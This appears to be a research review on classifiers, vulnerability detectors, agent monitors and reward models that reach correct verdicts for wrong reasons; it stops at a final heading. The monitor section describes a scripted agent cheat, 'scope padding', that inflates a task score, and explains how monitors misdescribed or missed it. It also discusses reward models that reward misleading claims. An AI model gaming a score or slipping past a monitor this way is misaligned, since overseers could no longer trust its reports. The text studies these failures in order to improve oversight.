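McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, asked whether the same model design would learn the same thing each time it was trained. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pretrained language model and using the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label.

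The runs were almost indistinguishable on MNLI's standard test. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on 526.

On HANS the runs were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where all the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The results for the five types of sentence in that category were:

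| What differs | First sentence | False conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
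| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the swapped sentences, the worst run classified every first sentence as implying the second, while the best run rejected that implication for 66% of the pairs. Yet the two runs' scores on the standard test differed by at most 1.2 percentage points.

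The runs' agreement on the standard test did not reveal that some had learned much more about word order than others, even after a correction for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 84% of the time, with three possible labels, would agree on 0.84² + 0.16²/2, or about 72%, of examples. The runs agreed on 93.1%. The CAPA formula of Goel and colleagues gives about 0.75 if the runs are treated as fully confident, so they shared far more mistakes than independent models would.

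On the passive sentences, by contrast, every run failed almost completely, so retraining would have produced 100 classifiers that agreed on the wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues think the likely cause is that many weight settings fit the training data equally well, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful runs used grammatical features, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The two groups also lay in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings where training error is low.

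Even the best run was right only 55% of the time across the whole category, so none of the runs had mastered the grammar. A current language model would probably make few of these mistakes. But the experiment's main lesson is that a standard test can fail to distinguish classifiers that have learned different things, and that doesn't depend on BERT's weaknesses.

### The same result in other fields

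D'Amour and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on images, medical data and text. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted its accuracy on the altered images.

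They also tested the runs on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs of runs disagreed on 51% of its images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of that rise is expected because accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, and models that make more mistakes can disagree more often. However, accuracy also varied more between runs than randomly scattered errors would explain, which suggests some runs had learned more useful features than others.

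In another experiment, ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them were equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the fifth. A hospital that tested both only on the familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either. Reward models trained with different seeds can also behave differently from one another when the data change.

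### How researchers infer a classifier's reasons

Researchers have three main ways of inferring a classifier's reasons.

The first is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the final score and works backwards through the network. Each unit divides its credit among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

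credit passed from unit *j* to unit *i* = (contribution of *i* to *j* / total contributions to *j*) × credit of *j*.

If a unit has 6 points of credit and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2 points. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a heatmap whose values add up to the final score.

The second way, used mostly for text, is to extract a rationale, which is a set of highlighted words that supposedly account for the label. Researchers check the rationale by hiding words from the classifier. If the classifier is 90% confident given the whole text and still 85% confident given only the highlighted words, those words are nearly sufficient for its decision. If its confidence falls to 30% when the highlighted words are hidden, they are also comprehensive, meaning that little of the evidence lies elsewhere.

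The third method is to edit the input and see whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag. D'Amour and colleagues used it to look for gender stereotypes in 100 BERT models trained to rate how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. Across the models, the correlation between the gap in the two ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models were about equally good at the main task.

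Edits give the most direct evidence that a feature matters, but someone first has to think of the feature. Attribution can suggest which edits to try.

### Why attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods can both be correct and still give different results for the same classifier, because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier flags any change where the file name contains "payment" or there is no refund limit, and one change has both features. One method deletes each feature in turn and measures how much the score drops. Deleting either one leaves the flag in place, so both features get zero credit. Another method, based on Shapley values, adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects. Whichever feature is added first triggers the flag, so each gets half the credit.

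Attribution methods also have to define what it means for a feature to be absent. A method that hides the file name might replace it with one chosen at random, or with one that typically goes with the rest of the change. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that these choices give the same results only when the features are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and recommend that researchers report theirs.

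The disagreements are large in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work and had no principled way to resolve them.

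Anyone comparing two classifiers should therefore use the same explanation method and settings for both, because an apparent difference in their reasons may otherwise come from the method. Agreement between methods isn't conclusive either, because developers can train classifiers to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to adjust during training.

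*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a classifier's faults from those of the method used to extract its rationales. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then extracted rationales with two methods, MaRC and ISR. A legal expert read the rationales for ten cases and found that they neither supported the outcome nor were enough to reach it in seven cases for MaRC and nine for ISR. Many were fragments, such as "stated that, based".

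Yet MaRC had done well on automatic tests of faithfulness. It scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (higher is better for both), compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words. The classifier may really have relied on legally meaningless words. Or the methods may have cut up meaningful passages, as the expert noticed that highlights sometimes left out a key term immediately before or after them.

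The high scores are not conclusive, because MaRC chooses words by optimising for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which gives it an advantage on tests of those properties. ISR did better than MaRC on a different test, which removes the highlighted words and retrains the classifier. The study had one expert judge ten cases, so it provides better evidence against relying on these rationales than about what the classifier had learned.

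### Sets of equally accurate models

Researchers now often study such models as a group. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. Models in the set may differ in their predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "explanation multiplicity" for cases where several explanations of one prediction seem equally plausible, so the term can also cover two explanation methods disagreeing about one model.

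Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, study a narrower effect, closer to divergent agreement, which they call decision-basis multiplicity. Two models of similar accuracy give the same input the same label, but based on different features. To measure this, they took pairs of models that had given the same label, used the same attribution method to find each model's most important features, such as the top 10%, and calculated what fraction the two lists shared.

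The early studies varied either one random factor or several at once. Apicella and colleagues tested three separately: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. For each factor, they trained 100 models on each of five datasets, and repeated this for several training settings. On tabular data, the models' important features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. On images, the effects of the three factors differed less.

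The number of equally accurate models was a poor measure of how much they differed. On tabular data, varying the starting weights produced fewer models close to the best, but those models disagreed more in both their labels and their features. To check whether a classifier's reasons are stable, a developer therefore has to retrain it from new starting weights and compare the results.

These networks were small, and Apicella and colleagues warn that attribution doesn't prove what caused a label. But their four attribution methods showed similar trends, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

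Some developers now try to limit the variation during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently. It proposes fixing in advance which concepts a model can use and how it assigns credit to them. Different runs would still produce different weights, but researchers could compare the models' reasons in the same terms.

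## Judges and monitors that reach correct verdicts by faulty reasoning

Researchers have to infer a classifier's reasons, but LLM judges and monitors can write theirs down. If researchers know the true reason in each case, they can compare it with the written one and count how often a correct verdict comes with a false reason.

Software vulnerabilities are useful for counting correct verdicts given with wrong reasons, because developers who fix a security flaw usually leave a record of what was wrong, including a public description and the lines they changed. A model that reviews the old code may correctly flag it as vulnerable but point to the wrong lines. These counts measure whether the stated reason is true, not whether it produced the verdict.

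### Flagging the right code for the wrong flaw

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged as vulnerable a function that turns connection details into text. The function's call to strncpy, a text-copying routine, could read past the end of the data. Claude instead blamed a later call to sprintf, another text routine, and called the use of strncpy "good practice".

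To see how common this is, the researchers used 114 real vulnerabilities, each with the code before and after the repair. GPT-5 summarised the cause of each one from the public description, the code change and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 of them without seeing GPT-5's summaries, and their answers matched the summaries every time. People determined the cause of the other 14, where GPT-5 had found the evidence inconclusive.

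Ten models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, then judged both versions of the code under two prompts. One prompt included a hint naming the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the true one. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) were based on wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it.

Grading errors probably don't explain much of this. Experts checked 400 of GPT-5's grades and disagreed with 9% of the grades that marked the reasoning as wrong and 1.5% of those that marked it as right. If the same error rates apply to the correct verdicts, the corrected figure is about 29%.

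The difficulty of the task matters more. The models were right on only 2,394 of 4,560 verdicts (52.5%), and guessing would have given 50% without any understanding, so the 30.3% shouldn't be applied to tasks that overseers do well. In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues also tried two coding agents that could look up other parts of the software. Claude Code scored 78% and Codex 81% on reasoning F1, which combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of vulnerabilities it finds, counting a vulnerability as found only if the model states its true cause. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had scored between about 29% and 50% in the main experiment.

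On the other hand, the 30.3% may understate how often correct flags gave the wrong cause. Only 2,280 of the verdicts concerned vulnerable code, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include passes of repaired code, for which the scoring scheme doesn't require a matching cause. For some models, the rate for flags alone was far higher. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable code but gave the true cause for less than 10% of it, so more than seven in eight of its correct flags had the wrong cause.

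Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, counted only flags, and called a correct flag with a wrong explanation a "lucky hit". They tested three models on 100 pairs of vulnerable and repaired Python functions. Each model saw the function either alone or with whatever a second, cheaper model had found in the rest of the software. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations of the correct flags against the public description and the repair, considering whether the model had identified the right type of flaw, lines of code, root cause and method of attack. Two security researchers checked 50 of the grades; one agreed with 96% of them and the other with 94%.

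| Model | Code it could use | Vulnerable functions flagged | With the true reason | Lucky hits | Repaired functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 16 (41%) | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All the software | 80 | 36 | 44 (55%) | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 25 (46%) | 43 |
| GLM-4.7 | All the software | 59 | 32 | 27 (46%) | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 11 (26%) | 25 |
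| GPT-5.2 | All the software | 53 | 36 | 17 (32%) | 28 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 vulnerable functions when it had access to all the software, compared with 39 when it didn't. But the number it flagged for the right reason rose only from 23 to 36, so counting flags alone would overstate the improvement.

The last column suggests that many lucky hits come from a general tendency to flag functions. A model that flags 45 of 100 functions after their flaws are repaired would probably flag about as many before the repair, whether or not it had found the flaws. In every row, there are fewer lucky hits than flags on repaired functions, so this tendency could account for all of them. The models' explanations fit this too, since when their reasoning failed, they often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was.

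Sun and Meng's strict grading could inflate these figures. They counted a model's reasoning as wrong if it described a plausible flaw other than the documented one, and they also counted any flag on repaired code as wrong. But code can have two flaws, as in the payment example, so an unknown number of the lucky hits rest on reasons that are compatible with the documented one, not false. Lu and colleagues' figure has the same weakness, because GPT-5 marked a flag's reasoning as wrong if it named a different cause.

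### Checking the reasoning when nobody knows the cause

Outside a benchmark, a reviewer usually has no record of the true cause. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether a model's reasoning fits the code and is consistent with itself. Its system, VERA, has the model fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. For memory errors, the record lists the operations that reserve, release or use memory, the path the program takes through them, the state of the memory after each one, and the verdict. Software then checks most of the record mechanically, for instance whether each operation appears in the code and whether the verdict follows from the listed steps.

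One of their examples involves a use-after-free, where a program uses memory that it has already released. The function removes an entry from an index, releases the entry's memory and then wrongly tries to write the entry's name to a log. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but placed it too early in the function, because an outdated comment suggested that removing the entry from the index also released its memory. The same comment misled an LLM judge, which accepted the model's explanation.

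Hu and colleagues ran VERA on about 1,600 C and C++ functions with each of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4. Errors were about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones:

| Error in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Steps missing from the trace | 31% | 31% |
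| Wrong change of state | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict inconsistent with the reasoning | 64% | 59% |

The researchers conclude that models are right for the wrong reasons as often as they are simply wrong. But many of these errors may instead be slips in filling in a demanding form, with little bearing on how the model reached its verdict. Such slips would also be about equally common behind correct and incorrect verdicts. When the researchers planted errors in records to test the checks, the checks on state changes and verdict consistency caught every one. This shows that the checks work on such errors, but not that the errors in ordinary records undermine the models' arguments. Under either interpretation, a failed check is almost no help in judging whether the verdict is correct.

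The study also found that an LLM judge reading free-form explanations missed about 87% of the cases in which VERA found an error. This figure treats VERA's findings as correct, so any false alarms by VERA count as misses by the judge. The judge also read ordinary prose while VERA read structured records, and some of the errors may have appeared only in the records. The wording of the request also made a large difference. When the researchers gave the judge a list of VERA's eight checks, it reported far more errors, and on some checks it reported more than VERA did.

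VERA's human-checked evidence is more limited but easier to interpret. Two security experts read free-form explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The models' verdicts were right 46% to 60% of the time, but they identified the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of cases. So newer models still give correct verdicts on this task without correctly diagnosing the flaw.

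All six models in the main experiment wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, out of 1,468 that they all assessed. VERA found reasoning errors behind 98% of these false alarms. Hu and colleagues think the models reacted to code that resembled a vulnerability and then constructed a trace to justify the flag, which would make agreement between them weak evidence that a function is vulnerable.

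### Monitors that misdescribe what they flag

Researchers have examined the explanations of monitors much less closely. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), the most direct test, used a simulated office task. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could also edit the list, which made cheating possible. An agent that handled two of the four orders correctly could add two unrelated orders and complete them, raising its score from 2/4 to 4/6 without doing any more of the required work.

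Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of this cheat, called scope padding, and 25 in which an agent made honest mistakes on two orders. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, read the log of the agent's actions and flagged all 25 padded episodes and none of the honest ones. But all 25 explanations described the agent as removing required orders from the list, when it had added unrelated ones.

The instructions may have encouraged this mistake. In an earlier test with five padded episodes, the prompt that led Llama to flag all five covered only two kinds of manipulation: removing required orders and marking orders complete without evidence. A monitor using that prompt could flag padding only by misdescribing it as one of the two. Llama may have detected that the list had changed and chosen the closest category.

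A more capable monitor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake: it usually noticed the extra work in the 25 padded episodes but never flagged it as manipulation. On an earlier set of episodes with the two known kinds of manipulation, it had caught 9 of 14 attempts, compared with 4 for Llama given the same inputs. On the padded episodes, 82 of its 100 explanations, written under several prompts and levels of evidence, mentioned orders outside the task. Even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, which clearly covers padding, Gemini treated these episodes as unfinished work.

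A reviewer who trusted whichever monitor described the log more accurately would have let all 25 cheats through. An accurate description doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, and here Gemini also had to work out how adding orders affected the score. The experiment covers only one artificial task and one scripted version of the cheat, and Gemini ran with minimal reasoning, so the results can't show how common either mistake is.

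Other monitors seem to react to particular words. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor the written reasoning of six models. In one example, a model said it had relied on a hint hidden in the question's metadata, and the monitor excused this as reasonable. More often, the monitor erred by flagging too much. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers estimate that in 55% of cases the monitor flagged a response even though the model had resisted the hint and kept its original answer. They suspect the monitor was reacting to the mention of a hint, whether or not the model had followed it.

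If so, many of the monitor's correct flags would rest on the same poor reason. However, the researchers estimated the 55% rather than counting it directly. They multiplied the share of all responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its answer. This is accurate only if the monitor flagged those responses as often as the others, so the figure can't show whether the monitor distinguished between them.

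### Asking monitors for evidence

Making a monitor quote the passage that justifies its flag might prevent such mistakes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models and 1,505 pairs of good and bad responses. Under one prompt the monitor gave only a verdict, and under the other it also had to quote evidence whenever it reported misbehaviour.

The effect of requiring monitors to quote evidence depended on the kind of misbehaviour. For safety violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request, monitors missed fewer bad responses but raised many more false alarms. The researchers think the requirement encouraged monitors to read too much into passages that were easy to quote. For sycophancy, where a model gives a wrong answer because of a hint or the user's opinion, the requirement made little difference, and monitors still missed many cases.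 A hint's influence may be spread over the whole response, leaving no single passage to quote. For specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in its task, results varied more between monitors under the requirement.

The benchmark scores only the verdicts, not whether a monitor that correctly flagged a response quoted the right passage, so some of the extra catches may be lucky hits. The 2025 study of misleading hints has the same gap. Its researchers trained a monitor to write structured reports with evidence and a rationale, but their evaluation score depends only on what the monitor flagged.

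None of these studies of monitors reports how often, in ordinary use, monitors flag correctly for the wrong reasons. The closest figure is Kezendirane's 25 out of 25, which covers one small monitor and one scripted cheat. The vulnerability detection figures can't be used to estimate that rate because they come from a different task, on which most of the models did little better than guessing.

### What a wrong reason costs

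A correct flag with a wrong reason can still be a useful alarm. A reviewer who opened the log after one of Llama's 25 flags might well have noticed the added orders. But a busy reviewer might check only the claim in the explanation, find that the agent had removed nothing, and dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

If the reviewer accepts the explanation, the developer may repair the wrong code. A developer who followed Claude's report on the connection function would probably have rewritten the call to sprintf and left strncpy alone. Running Claude again might not reveal the mistake. If sprintf had triggered the flag, the new version could pass with its original flaw intact, and the second verdict would seem to confirm the repair.

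A warning can also persist after a developer makes the right repair. Using all the software, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired function in 38 of Sun and Meng's 100 pairs. A developer who had correctly fixed one of those functions would still have seen the warning, and might have gone on changing sound code. Rerunning the detector is a good test of a repair only if the detector responds to the flaw.

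A detector that relies on an accidental cue may also fail once the cue is gone. Lu and colleagues tested for this with 100 programs from Juliet, a public collection of small programs with known flaws. They renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that left the flaws in place. The ten models' average reasoning F1 fell from 53% to 27% without a hint about the type of flaw, and from 62% to 48% with one. Some of the loss may have other causes, since the models could have seen the original programs in training and the extra code makes a program harder to read. Still, a model that identified flaws from the code's logic should have been affected much less.

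Llama's perfect score on scope padding may be fragile in the same way. The 25 honest episodes contained wrong entries but, as Kezendirane describes them, no additions to the list. A monitor that flagged every change to the list would have scored just as well, but it would also flag an agent that had a good reason to add an order and miss one that inflated its score without changing the list.

Training a monitor on known cases can strengthen its dependence on familiar cues. In the AutoMonitor-Bench study, Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on new insecure examples fell from 59% to zero, and it raised false alarms on 3% of the secure ones. But it missed 86% of cases where code exploited loopholes in the task, more than before the training.

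## Reward models that prefer the right answer for the wrong reason

A monitor that flags code for the wrong reason misleads whoever reads the flag. When a reward model prefers an answer for the wrong reason, it also changes the model it is training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the answers.

Suppose two reward models score an agent's changes to the online shop's code. One gives higher scores to changes that limit refunds, the other to changes whose descriptions mention a refund limit. While nearly all descriptions are accurate, the two agree on nearly every change. An agent trained with the first learns to limit refunds, but an agent trained with the second can earn the same score by writing that a change limits refunds when it doesn't. Once it does, the two reward models disagree, but only about these new changes, which didn't exist when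 the developer compared the models.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, a collection of paired AI answers compared by experts, Qwen3-14B chose the preferred answer 74.1% of the time and RRM-32B 74.7%. On two other tests, they differed by less than a percentage point. The researchers then used each one to train a copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the other copy's performance collapsed.

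The two reward models differed in how often their reasons held up. Gemini 3 Pro compared their written reasons with reference ones on HelpSteer3, and the reasons did not match for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's. Across all the reward models in the experiment, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the models they were used to train, while the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a matching reason had a correlation of 0.95.

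That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six reward models give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure is still the better predictor, but accuracy looks much more useful than it did with RRM-32B included.

A controlled comparison by Lai and colleagues supports the same view. They trained reward models from the same starting points and data, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others only when the reason also matched a reference. Models trained with the larger reward models averaged 59.4 across eight tests when only the verdict had counted and 61.7 when the reason had counted too. With the smaller reward models, the averages were 57.6 and 59.7. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, using human reviews where it had them, and also judged the matches in the evaluation. A reason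 marked "wrong" may therefore sometimes be one that Gemini wouldn't have given.

### Comparing a model's reasons with human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with those of human reviewers. The researchers took 1,000 HelpSteer3 cases, split equally between general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 divided the reviewers' comments on each case into atomic reasons, each making one specific point. It merged duplicates and dropped vague remarks, such as comments that one answer was better overall. The researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons, which averaged 4.37 reasons per case.

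The model under test sees the same two answers, lists its reasons in order of importance and chooses an answer. The researchers fixed the number of reasons, for example at five, so that models couldn't gain by writing longer lists. Another language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully each of these reasons expresses each human reason. A reason too general to locate the problem gets 0.

Each model reason can count towards only one human reason, and each human reason can count only once. Software finds the pairing with the highest total score. If *S*ₖ is that total for case *k*, *H*ₖ is the number of human reasons and *N* is the number of cases, then

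rationale consistency = (1/*N*) × the sum of *S*ₖ/*H*ₖ over all cases.

The one-to-one rule stops a broad complaint, such as "answer A ignores the instructions", from earning credit for every instruction that answer A broke.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100. The human reviewers preferred answer B, and their comments contained four reasons:

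| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

The OpenAI models o3-mini and o3 both chose B. But o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length. o3 reported that at least two of A's advertisements were over the limit, and mentioned both the missing name and B's own omission. o3-mini therefore scored 0/4 on this case, and o3 scored 3/4.

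o3-mini and o3 could have quite different effects as reward models. A model trained on o3-mini's preferences might learn to write "under 100 characters" above advertisements of any length, which o3 would probably penalise.

### The results for 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy varied little, from roughly 76% to 82%, while rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4. More accurate models generally found more of the human reasons, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, though the two were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy.

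The researchers conclude from the ceiling near 0.4 that even the best models have much to learn about human judgement. But the human list can combine comments from three reviewers, so a careful person working alone would probably miss some of it too. A score of 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were bad. A fairer benchmark than a perfect score of 1 would be how well one reviewer's reasons match those of the others.

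To check the measure, the researchers first replaced Qwen3 Plus, the model that matched the reasons, with DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of model scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983. They then tested several models on 207 creative-writing cases reviewed by different people. The models' ranking was similar, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

These checks suggest that the ranking doesn't depend much on the matching model or the reviewers. They don't test whether a low-scoring model has poor reasons, because both matching models counted only the reviewers' points.

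### Rewarding the reason along with the verdict

Wang and colleagues also used the human reasons to train reward models. The usual method gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so o3 and o3-mini would both earn 1 on the advertising case. The new method multiplies two scores:

reward = rationale score × verdict score.

The rationale score depends on how many human reasons the model finds and how early it lists them. At each position with a matched reason, software calculates the fraction of reasons listed so far that match. It then divides the sum of these fractions by the number of human reasons. If o3's three matched reasons came first, its rationale score would be (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If two unmatched reasons came before them, it would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. o3-mini would earn 0 despite its correct verdict, as would a model with excellent reasons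 but the wrong verdict.

The researchers trained two Qwen models with each method and tested them on RM-Bench, where the answers differ subtly, and JudgeBench, which has difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × rationale | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
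| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × rationale | 87.1% | 82.0% |

They then used both versions of the larger reward model to train another language model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, the trained model scored 69.1% with the new reward model and 62.0% with the verdict-only one. The benefit was less clear on difficult general prompts, where the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

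Training only for correct verdicts made the stated reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 25% before training to 21%, whereas the combined reward raised it to 37%. Some of that rise is unsurprising, because the training rewarded matches with human reasons from the same collection. On creative writing, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only from 23.9% to 25.3%, while verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%. Lai and colleagues found a similar decline in one of their models. Verdict-only training raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%.

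Rewarding only the rationale failed in a different way. Because the verdict didn't affect the reward, the model sometimes argued for one answer and chose the other, which happened in 7.8% of cases. Adding the two scores, with 80% of the weight on the rationale, raised the rate of contradictions to 16.5%. Under that scheme, a model with perfect reasons gets a reward of 0.8 even if its verdict is wrong. Multiplying the scores reduced the rate to 0.9%.

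Yet the additive version was slightly more accurate, scoring 87.8% on RM-Bench and 83.1% on JudgeBench. A developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it, even though its reasons contradicted its verdicts about eighteen times as often.

### What a missing human reason shows

A model can give good reasons for its verdict without matching any of the human ones. One HelpSteer3 case compared two lists of moves for a video-game character. The human reasons were that answer B got the setting's name wrong, formatted its list inconsistently and left out a section called "Unique Abilities". The model trained only on verdicts pointed out that B had written "novelists" for "movelist" and misspelled the character's name. Both errors were real, but the model got no credit for them because they weren't on the human list. It also said that answer A included all the required sections, naming "Unique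 Abilities", but got no credit for the human point that B lacked that section.

The method for splitting the reviews contributes to this problem. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep only faults, so a model can lose credit for a valid reason if it words that reason as a strength of the answer it prefers. Human reasons can also be debatable. Many companies use hashtags in advertisements, for instance, so o3 may have been right not to count them against answer A.

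The measure also doesn't penalize false reasons, except by the space they take up on a fixed-length list. If o3 had added two invented faults to its three good reasons, it would still have scored 3/4. Low rationale consistency is therefore better evidence that a model overlooked something than that it reasoned badly.

Other evidence suggests that verdict-only training did make the reasons worse. The share of reasons that cited specific evidence from the answers fell from 93.6% before training to 45.4% after it. A reason that cites nothing specific is poor even if the reviewers' list is incomplete. The share that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

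In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) score reasons without comparing them to human reference reasons. Their method, DeCert, uses language models to check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the reasons cover the important differences between the answers, and whether the verdict follows. It multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so one serious weakness lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their average is 0.63.

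DeCert then creates training pairs in which both judgements reach the correct verdict but one has better reasons. Adding these pairs raised an average-precision measure of agreement with human reasons from 0.22 to 0.26, even though the training never used those reasons. This suggests that the human lists capture some of what makes a reason good. DeCert's own weakness is that a language model decides which differences are important.

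A more basic problem is that the reasons a reward model gives may not be the ones behind its choice. It could learn to write a convincing list of faults while still choosing the longer answer. Even a model that rarely contradicts itself could do this, because it can choose first and then write reasons that fit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish what produced the verdicts.

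There is some evidence that training on reasons changes how models reach verdicts as well as what they write. Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second, but they seldom state this reason. When Sun and colleagues added the pairs with better and worse reasons, the share of RM-Bench cases that a model judged correctly in both orders rose from 46.7% to 52.9%, even though they had not trained it on swapped answers. Wang and colleagues' models scored better on JudgeBench, which also suggests that the models reach verdicts differently, but not that their written reasons describe the change.

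Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term originally applied only to a system that has different aims from its developers and behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims later. Praising emoji instead of counting characters requires no hidden aim or plan. Verdict-only training can produce wrong reasons because it doesn't penalise them, so these results are not evidence that reward models scheme against their developers.

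### Averaging several reward models

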